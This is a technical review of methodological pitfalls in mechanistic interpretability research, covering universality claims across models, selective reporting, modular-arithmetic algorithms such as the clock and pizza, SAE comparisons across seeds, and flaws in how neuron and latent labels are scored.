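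Researchers may not notice when the texts they use to choose a label broaden it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a feature labelled "honesty" because it separates honest texts from dishonest ones. If the honest texts are also more formal, "formality" fits just as well. They conclude that the label belongs to the feature and the contrasting texts together, not to the feature alone. Reusing the texts on a second model can therefore produce a false match. If the features in both models respond only to formality, both will pass the test for honesty, and the models will appear to share an honesty feature. Broad labels can also do well on the usual scoring tests.

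A broad label can be accurate. For example, two heads may both copy information from earlier tokens. Researchers exaggerate universality when they report agreement on a broad label like this as if it were agreement on a narrower one.

### Selective reporting

The last effect can occur even if no researcher makes a mistake. Suppose that 100 teams each look for a known component in a different model, that 40 of the models have it, and that every team gets the right answer. If 90% of the matches and 30% of the non-matches are published, the literature will contain 36 matches and 18 non-matches. The published match rate is then 67%, although the true rate is 40%. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat this "selective reporting of accurate results" as a different bias from the distortion that double dipping causes. Checking the published papers one by one would not reveal this bias, since all of them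 are correct.

Lan and colleagues describe conditions in which this could happen. They write that negative results, replications and partial results often do not fit into a paper and end up scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private correspondence. They also list cherry-picking, or showing a method only on favourable tasks or hand-picked examples, among the field's common pitfalls. They do not estimate how often matches and non-matches go unpublished. The bias could even run the other way, because a well-argued failure to find induction heads in a model might attract more attention than another report of finding them. The 67% depends entirely on the assumption that matches are three times as likely to be published as non-matches.

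### How far claims go beyond their methods

In related work, two audits from 2026 measured how often interpretability papers word their claims more strongly than their methods justify. Joshi and colleagues graded both the method and the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers on a three-step scale. The lowest step covers claims about association, which can be supported by observing, for example, that a latent is active on Arabic text. The middle step covers claims about the effect of an intervention, such as ablating that latent. The highest step covers claims that a component is necessary or is the only mechanism, and claims about what would have happened on a particular input. They counted a gap when a claim's wording was on a higher step than its method.

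A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main rating, and people defined the steps and oversaw the work. This rating found a gap in 53.5% of the claims, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The figure was 47% when the researchers disregarded gaps that rested only on conventional phrases, such as "the circuit", and 41.9% when the same model rated the claims again in an automated run with a fixed prompt. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

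Joshi and colleagues tested whether the ratings were consistent by having seven language models grade every claim. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording, so only the ratings of methods met the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set beforehand. They acknowledge that models trained on much the same literature may share errors. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction.

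The result depends heavily on how one reads a few common verbs. The raters' instructions put "encodes" on the highest step, so a paper that used a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a property had a gap of two steps. The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest step, where the same sentence would have no gap. The raters also graded hedged claims, such as "may encode", as if they were unhedged. Joshi and colleagues say their figures measure how readers could take the wording and should not be cited as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

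Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the conditions under which their causal claims follow from their experiments. One such condition is that replacing a component's activation does not activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. They chose ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. None had a section on these assumptions. Five presented a measure of success, such as the size of an ablation's effect, as causal support without stating what else must hold, and three did so in part. The other two, which clearly distinguished measures of success from causal support, were critiques of existing methods.

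Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Between 19 and 26 of the papers made this substitution, depending on how they resolved the coders' disagreements. The coders' agreement (Cohen's kappa, which has the same reference points as Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.43 on that question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, and they regard this as the robust result. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which were very unlikely to reveal such a section. The ten-paper audit is better evidence on this point, despite its small size.

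Both audits concern causal claims about individual models, so they don't measure the rate of false matches between models. They are relevant because later searches use such claims as templates. If researchers call what they found "the circuit" for a task when they have shown only that it is sufficient, those studying the next model have little reason to look for an alternative.

### What nobody has measured, and what exhaustive comparison avoids

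No study appears to have directly measured confirmation bias or selective reporting in interpretability. Such measurement is at least partly possible. In *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings*, neuroscientists tried to estimate how much double dipping there was in their own past work. Interpretability researchers have shown that standard methods return findings from random networks and that the same evidence can fit several mechanisms, but not how often this leads someone to report a familiar component that is not there. The claim that selective reporting inflates universality is supported only by argument.

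The total effect is also unmeasured, and it isn't the sum of the separate effects, because they compound. Suppose again that 40 of 100 models have the component, and that teams wrongly find it in 76% of the other 60. They would report matches in about 86 models. If they published 90% of the matches and 30% of the non-matches, the published rate would be 95%. If they used a stricter test and published matches and non-matches at the same rate, it would be close to 40%. These inputs are made up, and no data yet show which outcome is nearer the truth.

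Those who believe that networks share many parts can reply that some of the best evidence did not come from a search for named components. Gurnee and colleagues measured recurrence before they named any families of neurons, and Chen and Bonner took a similar approach when they scored dimensions. Without a named component to look for, nobody could count an ambiguous case as an example of it. In neuroscience, Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly note that analysing and reporting every location in the brain avoids selection altogether, provided the analysis accounts for the number of tests.

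That condition matters because an exhaustive comparison still picks the best match from many candidates. The GPT-2 study guarded against chance matches by using a baseline of rotated neurons. Exhaustive comparison also reduces selective reporting within a study, because neurons that fail to match are counted along with those that succeed. It does less to prevent overly broad matches, since two strongly correlated neurons can still respond to different things.

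The reply is persuasive for the components that researchers have compared in this way, but it also weakens the claim of universality, since the exhaustive count in GPT-2 found few universal neurons. The reply also doesn't apply to induction heads and other named circuits, where researchers usually start from the description and then look for a component that fits it.

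## The case that sameness depends on the level of description

The medium-sized GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues compared look very different when judged by the number of matching neurons, but nearly identical in how their neurons' effects on the output change with depth. Some researchers conclude that one can't say whether these models share the same parts without first choosing a level of comparison.

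Trott illustrates this with a hypothetical finding in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Suppose that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, the smallest of a family of open language models, attach adjectives to their nouns. Because head numbers are arbitrary, the same two heads may not do this if the model is retrained with a new seed. Any claim that carries over to other models would have to be broader, and there are several possible broader claims.

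### Trott's five axes

Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence". He takes the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains are alike and researchers classify cells by their gene expression, connections or firing patterns. Two circuits correspond in function if they meet the same functional criteria, for example if knocking out either one changes its model's behaviour in the same way. They correspond in development if they form at similar points in training, and in position if they sit in the same layer or at the same relative depth. They correspond relationally if they connect to other components in similar ways. For example, every induction head depends on an earlier head that copies information forward. They correspond in configuration if they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

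Trott considers only the function axis strictly necessary. He argues that the others are still informative, since if two circuits do the same job but form at different times, researchers can ask what delayed one of them. Induction heads do well on four of the five axes, and he knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth, configuration.

His case study of 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token, covers two axes. He took nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ran them on English stories at 16 points in training, and recorded the highest 1-back score of any head at each point. At every size, the score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The curves had a mean correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier,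 climbed more steeply and reached higher peaks. The heads' positions were less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was little consistency beyond a weak tendency towards the middle layers.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Most of the 16 checkpoints come from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, so a typical curve stays low and then rises once, and any two curves of that shape will correlate strongly. Trott also cites research in which several kinds of circuit begin to form between 2 and 10 billion tokens. A component with a different job could therefore follow much the same curve during training as a 1-back head.

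### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks trained on arithmetic are better for studying levels of description, because researchers can work out almost everything such a network does. The usual task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add this way with 59 numbers instead of 12.

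Earlier in 2023, Nanda and colleagues had found that a small transformer solves the task with an algorithm now called the clock. The network places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Here w = 2πk/59, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far apart successive numbers lie. To add a and b, the network adds their angles with the identities from school trigonometry, such as

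cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. On a single circle, the highest-scoring wrong answer still gets about 0.994, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different frequencies.

The identities require the network to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b, which attention can do. To see what happens when attention can't do this, Zhong and colleagues trained one ordinary transformer and one in which every position received the same fixed attention. Both networks placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but the one with fixed attention used a different algorithm, which the researchers named the pizza algorithm.

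The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, and the network works out which line the midpoint is nearest to, as if finding the right slice of a pizza. This requires only absolute values, which the neurons in an MLP can easily compute. The resulting score for c is

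|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. The factor shrinks to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For example, 11 and 5 add up to 4 while 12 and 6 add up to 6, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so a single pizza can't tell them apart. Using several circles makes up for this, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

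The two formulas make different predictions, which Zhong and colleagues tested. When they left the fixed-attention network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference in this way. They also measured how similarly the scores respond to small changes in a's position and in b's. The responses should match in a pizza, where only the midpoint matters, but generally not in a clock. The similarity was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

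With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher searching for known mechanisms who had read only about the clock would have found the circles and seen that the clock formula explained most of the variance, and might well have reported another instance of the clock mechanism.

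Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers, varying the strength of attention between fixed and ordinary. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some seemed to use both, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas. These results apply only to networks that place the numbers on clean circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

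### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which allows a sum to be split into smaller sums. To add 10 and 9 on a 12-hour clock, one can add their remainders after division by 3, which gives 1 + 0 = 1, and after division by 4, which gives 2 + 1 = 3. The first result narrows the answer to 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second to 3, 7 or 11. Each of these groups of hours is called a coset, and the answer is 7, the only hour in both.

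This exact method does not work for 59, because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are groups of numbers that lie close together when the circle is counted in steps of a certain size. On a 12-hour clock, a neuron whose activity follows a wave of frequency 5 is positive for 2, 7, 12, 5 and 10, which are neighbours when counting in steps of five hours. Activity in one neuron narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it further until one candidate is well ahead. When the researchers replaced first-layer neurons in clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs with idealised waves, most of the networks remained accurate. The deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

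They also derived a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. If it uses m randomly chosen frequencies on a circle of n numbers, then the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is m, so δ is the lead as a fraction of that score. For an even chance of a lead of one quarter, the formula gives 6 frequencies when n is 59 and only 12 when n is 5,900, a hundred times as large. The researchers trained clocks, pizzas and MLPs on circles of widely varying sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception was MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings, which learned about n/2 frequencies. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduced the number sharply, but the researchers do not know why.

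Whether two of these networks are the same depends on which description one chooses:

| Description | A clock and a pizza | Two clocks with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right sum | same | same |
| First-layer neurons respond to approximate cosets | same | same |
| Adds angles by multiplying coordinates | different | same |
| Uses a particular set of frequencies | usually different | usually different |

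The right row depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know which inputs are most likely to cause errors needs the third row, because opposite pairs cause trouble for pizzas but not for clocks. The second row is enough for estimating how many frequencies a network will learn on a larger circle.

### Multiplying reorderings

The dispute over group multiplication began with a finer disagreement. In the matrix algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues reported, the score for a possible answer c is

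score(c) = the trace of ρ(a) · ρ(b) · ρ(c⁻¹)

where ρ(a) is the matrix for reordering a, c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. When c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity, which has the largest trace. The clock is a special case, in which the matrices are rotations of a circle.

Chughtai and colleagues reported this algorithm in all seven groups they studied, with four seeds for each group and architecture. In the network they examined most closely, scores calculated from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's actual scores. Across 50 seeds on the same group, the usual combination was the "sign" family, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the four-dimensional "standard" family. The label "multiplies matrices" applied to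 every network, but "uses the sign and standard families" applied only to some, so they concluded that the networks showed weak but not strong universality.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for reorderings of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion about the algorithm. They plotted a neuron's input before the step that sets negative values to zero, and noticed that it took only a few distinct values. The same was true of nearly every neuron, and the values corresponded to cosets. One example of a coset here is the set of all reorderings that put object 5 first.

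Stander and colleagues describe neurons that work by cancellation. A typical neuron assigns each of the two reorderings being combined one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The two values add up to zero exactly when the combined reordering puts a particular object in a particular place. If the neuron fires, that object must be somewhere else. Five objects and five places give 25 such tests, which are enough to identify any of the 120 reorderings. Every network also had at least two neurons that represent whether the combined reordering is even or odd. Stander and colleagues tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments, and they write that it took extensive effort to understand why their conclusions differed from those of Chughtai and colleagues.

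The mathematics explains part of the conflict. One can write a reordering of five objects as a five-by-five grid, with a 1 wherever an object lands and 0 everywhere else. Each entry records whether the reordering belongs to a certain coset. The whole grid is also a matrix representation of the reordering, made up of the standard family and a constant. A network that stores coset membership in its embeddings will therefore appear to store the standard family when a researcher tests for it. Chughtai and colleagues found that the standard family accounted for 93% of the variance in the embeddings and the sign family for the rest, as one would expect under either explanation.

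The accounts disagree about whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices or cancels values. Among the neurons associated with the standard family, the matrix for the combined reordering explained only 11% of the variance, and the separate matrices for a and b explained most of the rest. Chughtai and colleagues found that removing this 11% ruined the network's performance. But a network that tests for cosets must also carry information about the combined reordering in its hidden layer, so this ablation doesn't establish that the neurons multiply matrices.

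*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) restates the coset account in exact terms and proves that the coset pattern guarantees perfect accuracy only if several further conditions hold, including that a certain bias is zero. Stander and colleagues had not explicitly investigated how far their networks meet these conditions. McCracken and colleagues treat the coset account as a refutation of the matrix account, whereas Lan and colleagues report that both were partly right. McCracken and colleagues also use the coset account to connect modular addition and reorderings. Exact cosets are a special case of approximate ones, so the same coarse description covers both tasks, and they conjecture that it covers every finite group.

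### Two proposals for defining sameness

In both disputes, researchers had to work out each network's algorithm before they could compare it with another's. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to compare algorithms without first describing them. One algorithm can run on many circuits, and one circuit can fit several algorithms, so the method compares sets of circuits instead of single ones. The paper defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

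Nobody can list all the networks that implement an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva generate samples. They take a model and alter components that play no part in its behaviour on the task, which produces variants that should still run the same algorithm. They then check whether the model's internal activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, where closeness means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. They do the same starting from the second model. If s is the total number of times that a model's own variant was at least as close, over n rounds with two comparisons each, then

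congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If a model's own variant always wins, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If the two models run the same algorithm, each model's own variant should win about half the time, which makes congruity 1.

Sun and Toneva tried the method on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Congruity is therefore a matter of degree, and researchers have to choose a cutoff before calling two sorting networks "the same".

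They also tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had traced one circuit in the GPT-2 family and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier studies, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they use the same algorithm. A stronger test would compare models from the same family that, like the hand-written networks, are known to use different algorithms. The method also still requires some interpretation, since researchers must already know which components are irrelevant to the task.

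The other proposal is about features. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026), an independent researcher, claims that transformers trained from different seeds compute the same function but with their internal coordinates rotated. He trained an SAE on the residual stream of one Pythia-70M model and applied it to eight others that differed only in seed. From the third of the six layers onwards, the SAE's reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. He then ran the same text through each pair of models and fitted the single rotation that best aligned their activations. With that correction, the SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. The fitted rotations looked like ones drawn at random, so a direction in one model's coordinates is almost no help in finding the corresponding direction in another's.

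If features must match without a rotation, a model can fail to match an earlier checkpoint of itself. McCann compared one Pythia model after 3,000 training steps with the same model after 143,000. The SAE did worse than predicting the average until he rotated the activations, after which it explained 73% of the variance. Allowing a rotation is looser than requiring individual neurons to match, but stricter than allowing any linear map.

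But good reconstruction after a rotation doesn't show that two models have the same features. In a smaller transformer trained to track nested brackets, McCann also fed the SAE random noise with the same average and correlations between dimensions as the real activations. The SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance in the noise, almost as much as it did for another seed's activations after rotation. Much of the recovery could come from lining up the dimensions in which the activations vary most, whatever features the models have.

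McCann used a harder test, comparing when latents fire. In Pythia-70M, he correlated each latent's activity on one model with its activity on another. The mean correlation was close to zero at every layer before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. Between 15% and 51% of latents exceeded 0.5. Rotation accounts for some of the difference between seeds, but the models still agree only partly at the level of single latents.

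One of McCann's findings is hard to reconcile with his account. When he trained separate SAEs on transformers with different seeds, the directions in their dictionaries matched closely, with a mean similarity above 0.9. A random rotation in 512 dimensions makes almost every direction nearly perpendicular to its original, so even the best match among a few thousand latents should be poor. The dictionaries might match because the SAEs started from the same random values and changed little in training, in which case the match would not be evidence about the transformers.

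### When the level is too loose

An obvious objection to this approach is that universality is always true under a loose enough description, since any two networks that solve the same task have that in common. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) comes close to such a description in its treatment of the clock and the pizza. It hypothesises that networks do not learn fundamentally different solutions, because they all compute the same map from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. But once a network has placed the numbers on circles, that map is just modular addition, and the two camps disagree about the intermediate steps.

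Sun and Toneva make the problem precise with two extremes. If an interpretation specifies every detail of a circuit and allows only one way to match the two, only that exact circuit implements it, so no two different networks are ever the same. At the other extreme, an interpretation is a single box that turns inputs into outputs. If researchers may match this box to a network in any way they like, every circuit with the right outputs implements it. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, the same is true of more detailed interpretations if researchers may match them to the network without limits.

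Between these extremes, Sun and Toneva measure an interpretation's looseness by the greatest distance between any two of its implementations. They prove that the distance between two interpretations is at most the sum of their looseness, the difference between the models' representations, and some error terms. When the interpretations are very loose, their looseness accounts for most of the bound, so similar representations provide almost no evidence that the interpretations are equivalent.

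Defenders of a coarse description can reply that it is justified if it predicts something that success at the task does not already imply. The pizza formula meets this standard because it predicts errors on opposite pairs when only one circle remains, while the single box predicts only right answers. Trott similarly writes that progress would mean a classification that predicts which pairs of models will share mechanisms, and along which axes.

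The unified account of modular addition passes too, though less convincingly than it first appears. Its prediction about the number of frequencies held over a wide range of circle sizes, and a network can add correctly without the number growing so slowly, as the single-layer MLPs with n/2 frequencies show. But the formula behind the prediction adds up the clock's scores over several frequencies, so someone who had studied only clocks could have derived it without the idea of approximate cosets. The coarser description contributed the expectation that pizzas and MLPs would follow the same rule.

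Testing the conjecture about all finite groups would be more demanding. McCracken and colleagues point out that the cyclic groups of modular addition and the full permutation groups are opposite extremes, and they have not examined the groups in between. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on several of these intermediate groups, including the symmetries of a 59-sided polygon, and reported finding matrix multiplication in all the networks. If approximate cosets are the right level of description, the neurons in those networks should also respond to them.

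## Does a label say what the component responds to and does?

Comparing two models at any level starts with a description of what a component in the first model does. For neurons and SAE latents, this description is usually a label of a few words. A label can be right about what activates a component but wrong about how the component affects the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) points out that most existing labels describe only the inputs that activate a component. The usual scoring methods also test only whether the label describes those inputs correctly.

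### Predicting activations from a label

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, introduced a test that later work on SAEs adopted. One language model reads texts on which a neuron was strongly active and writes a label. A second model, the simulator, reads the label and a set of texts, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, with the tokens from all the texts pooled:

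score = average of (a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ (SD of a × SD of p)

Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the prediction, ā and p̄ are their averages, and SD is the standard deviation. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The score doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so a simulator that predicts from 0 to 10 isn't penalized if the real activations run from 0 to 3.

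Bills and colleagues scored each neuron partly on the texts that activated it most and partly on random texts, a mixture called top-and-random sampling. A neuron that responds to a rare topic would be inactive on almost all of a small random sample, which would leave the simulator with nothing to predict. Top-and-random sampling saves computation, but it also makes some bad labels look good.

Paulo and colleagues (2025), who labelled millions of SAE latents, added two tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model reads the label and a passage and decides whether anything in the passage fits the label. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit. Suppose a latent responds to years, and one passage is "The treaty of 1648 ended the war". The wrong label "treaties" would pass detection on this passage, which does mention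 a treaty. It should fail fuzzing, because the marked token is "1648". Researchers can score either test by its balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages judged correctly + share of inactive passages judged correctly)

Guessing gives 0.5, however many passages there are of each kind.

All these scores depend on the choice of texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that a single neuron in BERT seemed to represent different concepts in different datasets. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend testing a label on data that was not used to write it. This prevents overfitting, but researchers would need a different kind of text, not just fresh text from the same source, to reveal the problem with the BERT neuron.

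Researchers can also write new inputs to test a label. Huang and colleagues (2023) did this and scored labels by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that also activate the component, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Bricken and colleagues tested how well the Arabic latent detects Arabic script, not how well the label predicts the latent. Their "specificity" is therefore the label's recall, and their "sensitivity" is its precision.

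### Labels that are too broad

Suppose a neuron fires on 100 of a million tokens, and a researcher gives it a label that fits 10,000 tokens, including all of those 100. The label's recall is 100%, but its precision is only 1%, so anyone who used it to predict when the neuron fires would be wrong about 99 of every 100 tokens it fits.

Now suppose she tests the label on the 100 active tokens and 100 inactive ones chosen at random. The label fits 9,900 of the 999,900 inactive tokens, or 0.99%, so it will wrongly fit about one token in her sample. Its balanced accuracy is

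½ × (100% + 99.01%) ≈ 99.5%

The table compares this sample with the full text.

| Measure | All million tokens | 100 active and 100 random inactive tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 1% | about 99% |
| Correlation | 0.10 | about 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | about 99.5% |

Precision and correlation show that the label is bad on the full text but not on the balanced sample, where tokens that activate the neuron are 5,000 times as common as in ordinary text. Balanced accuracy does not show it on either. The problem gets worse with even fewer inactive tokens, and if the researcher used only five, the label would get a perfect score about 95% of the time.

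Such a score can also make two different neurons look like the same feature. If a neuron in a second model fired on a different 100 of the same 10,000 tokens, the label would score 99.5% for both neurons, although they never fire on the same token. Up to a hundred such neurons could fire on these tokens without overlapping.

Oikarinen and colleagues also show the opposite error. They imagine a "pets" neuron that fires on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The label "animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal, so recall cannot distinguish it from the correct label. The label "dog" has perfect precision because every picture of a dog activates the neuron. A measure called intersection over union divides the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron by the number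 that do either. The correct label, "pet", scores 1, while "dog" scores 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

They turned this idea into two sanity checks. In the missing labels test, they randomly mark half of the inputs that fit the correct label as not fitting, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they mark some inputs that don't fit as fitting, to imitate a label that is too broad. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. They ran the checks on neurons in hidden and final layers, and on linear probes, in both vision and language models. Of 18 measures, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision–recall curve.

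Recall failed, and therefore so did the common practice of showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the label fits them. Correlation failed when Oikarinen and colleagues computed it on a top-and-random sample, for the reason the table illustrates. According to their survey, Bricken and colleagues used a version of that sampling for their automatic label scores, but not for the Arabic latent.

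Another measure that failed is the difference in average activation between inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't. Suppose the neuron in the example has an activation of 1 on its 100 tokens and 0 elsewhere. The correct label gives a difference of exactly 1. A label that fits only 50 of the 100 tokens gives 0.99995, because the 50 it misses are averaged with almost a million tokens that have an activation of 0.

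A reliable measure must pass both checks, but passing them doesn't guarantee reliability, because the extra labels are random, whereas real mistakes tend to involve related things. A researcher who suspects that a label is too broad should therefore include examples that fit the label but don't activate the component. In the million-token example, a balanced test with such examples would lower the score from 99.5% to 50%.

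### High scores without the label

A scorer can also do well by exploiting how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for simple rules that score highly while ignoring both the label and the text. The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores labels for SAE latents and their test results. Chen drew 500 latents at random from an SAE for GPT-2 small and analysed 1,001 stored fuzzing runs, all but one scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B.

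A typical run has twenty passages on which the latent is active and five on which it is not. Neuronpedia's software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens, centered on the token with the strongest activation. Across the 500 latents, the peak was on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active passages. The software marks the strongly active tokens, which nearly always include the ninth. In inactive passages it marks randomly chosen tokens, but it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so the marks fall on the same positions in every inactive passage and almost never on the ninth.

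Chen's rule was to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token had a mark. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979. The language models, which read the labels and the passages, averaged 0.838.

The 0.979 depends on marks that Neuronpedia did not keep. Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. If the marks on inactive passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, about what chance would give. A second rule avoids this uncertainty by using only the number of marks. Inactive passages all have the same fixed number, so the rule is to answer "yes" for any passage with a different number. It scored 0.969.

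For any such test, the best possible score from the marks alone has an exact limit:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + D)

D is the total variation distance between the marks on active and inactive passages. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups and 1 if no pattern occurs in both. When D is 0, every rule that uses only the marks scores exactly 0.5, so a scorer must use something other than the marks to do better. Chen worked out how to mark inactive passages so that D would be 0, but did not build a test that uses this method.

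The original simulation data have a similar flaw. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's most activating texts first. For 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Chen predicted activity on the first five texts and none on the rest, and got an average correlation of 0.227. OpenAI's published simulations, which GPT-4 made from the labels, averaged 0.160. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, so its exact score is optimistic. The comparison still shows that, on this benchmark, a prediction based only on which texts came from the top of the range can score higher than a simulation made from the label.

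These results do not prove that language models take the shortcuts. The models rarely followed the ninth-token cue when it pointed to the wrong answer, but there were only 16 such stored items per model. Chen also preregistered a test of whether the cropping changes how latents rank. A single scorer, a commercial model called Jev that chooses among fixed answers, scored 49 latents on Neuronpedia's passages and on natural text cut at random points. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.732, and the test did not show that the cue had reordered the latents. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages for 44 of the 49 latents, but the two sets of text also differed in length and composition.

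Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best rule that ignores the label and if swapping in other latents' labels removes the advantage. The labels passed this test. On natural text, Jev scored a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the best rule based on position scored 0.015. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain information about when the latents fire, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in a latent's activity.

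Shuffling doesn't detect labels that are too broad, because even a label that is a hundred times too broad scores higher than one for an unrelated latent. It also can't distinguish something the network learned from a pattern already in the text, and the usual scores are high even for SAEs trained on random transformers.

### Testing what a component does

To test whether a label correctly describes what a component does, a researcher has to intervene on the component. She first states the effect she expects from the label, then ablates the component or clamps it (holds its activation at a chosen value). She can make the same change to randomly chosen components, as Gurnee and colleagues did in GPT-2, to check whether the effect is specific to the labeled component.

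Ronge and colleagues describe an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic. The model normally recommended walking when asked for the best way to reach a grocery store down the street. When the researchers clamped a latent labelled "transit infrastructure" at five times its highest activation, the model recommended walking across the bridge. This change fits the labels "transit infrastructure" and "bridges" equally well. A single successful intervention, like an input test with random negatives, does little to rule out labels that are somewhat too broad or too narrow.

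Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted latents with recognisable meanings and steered the model with them. But the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and latents on similar themes were hard to tell apart.

This sensitivity makes successful demonstrations less informative, because a researcher who tries five layers and ten strengths has 50 outputs to choose from. Ronge and colleagues had safety work in mind, and a label that holds only at one carefully chosen strength does not give the reliable control that such work would need.

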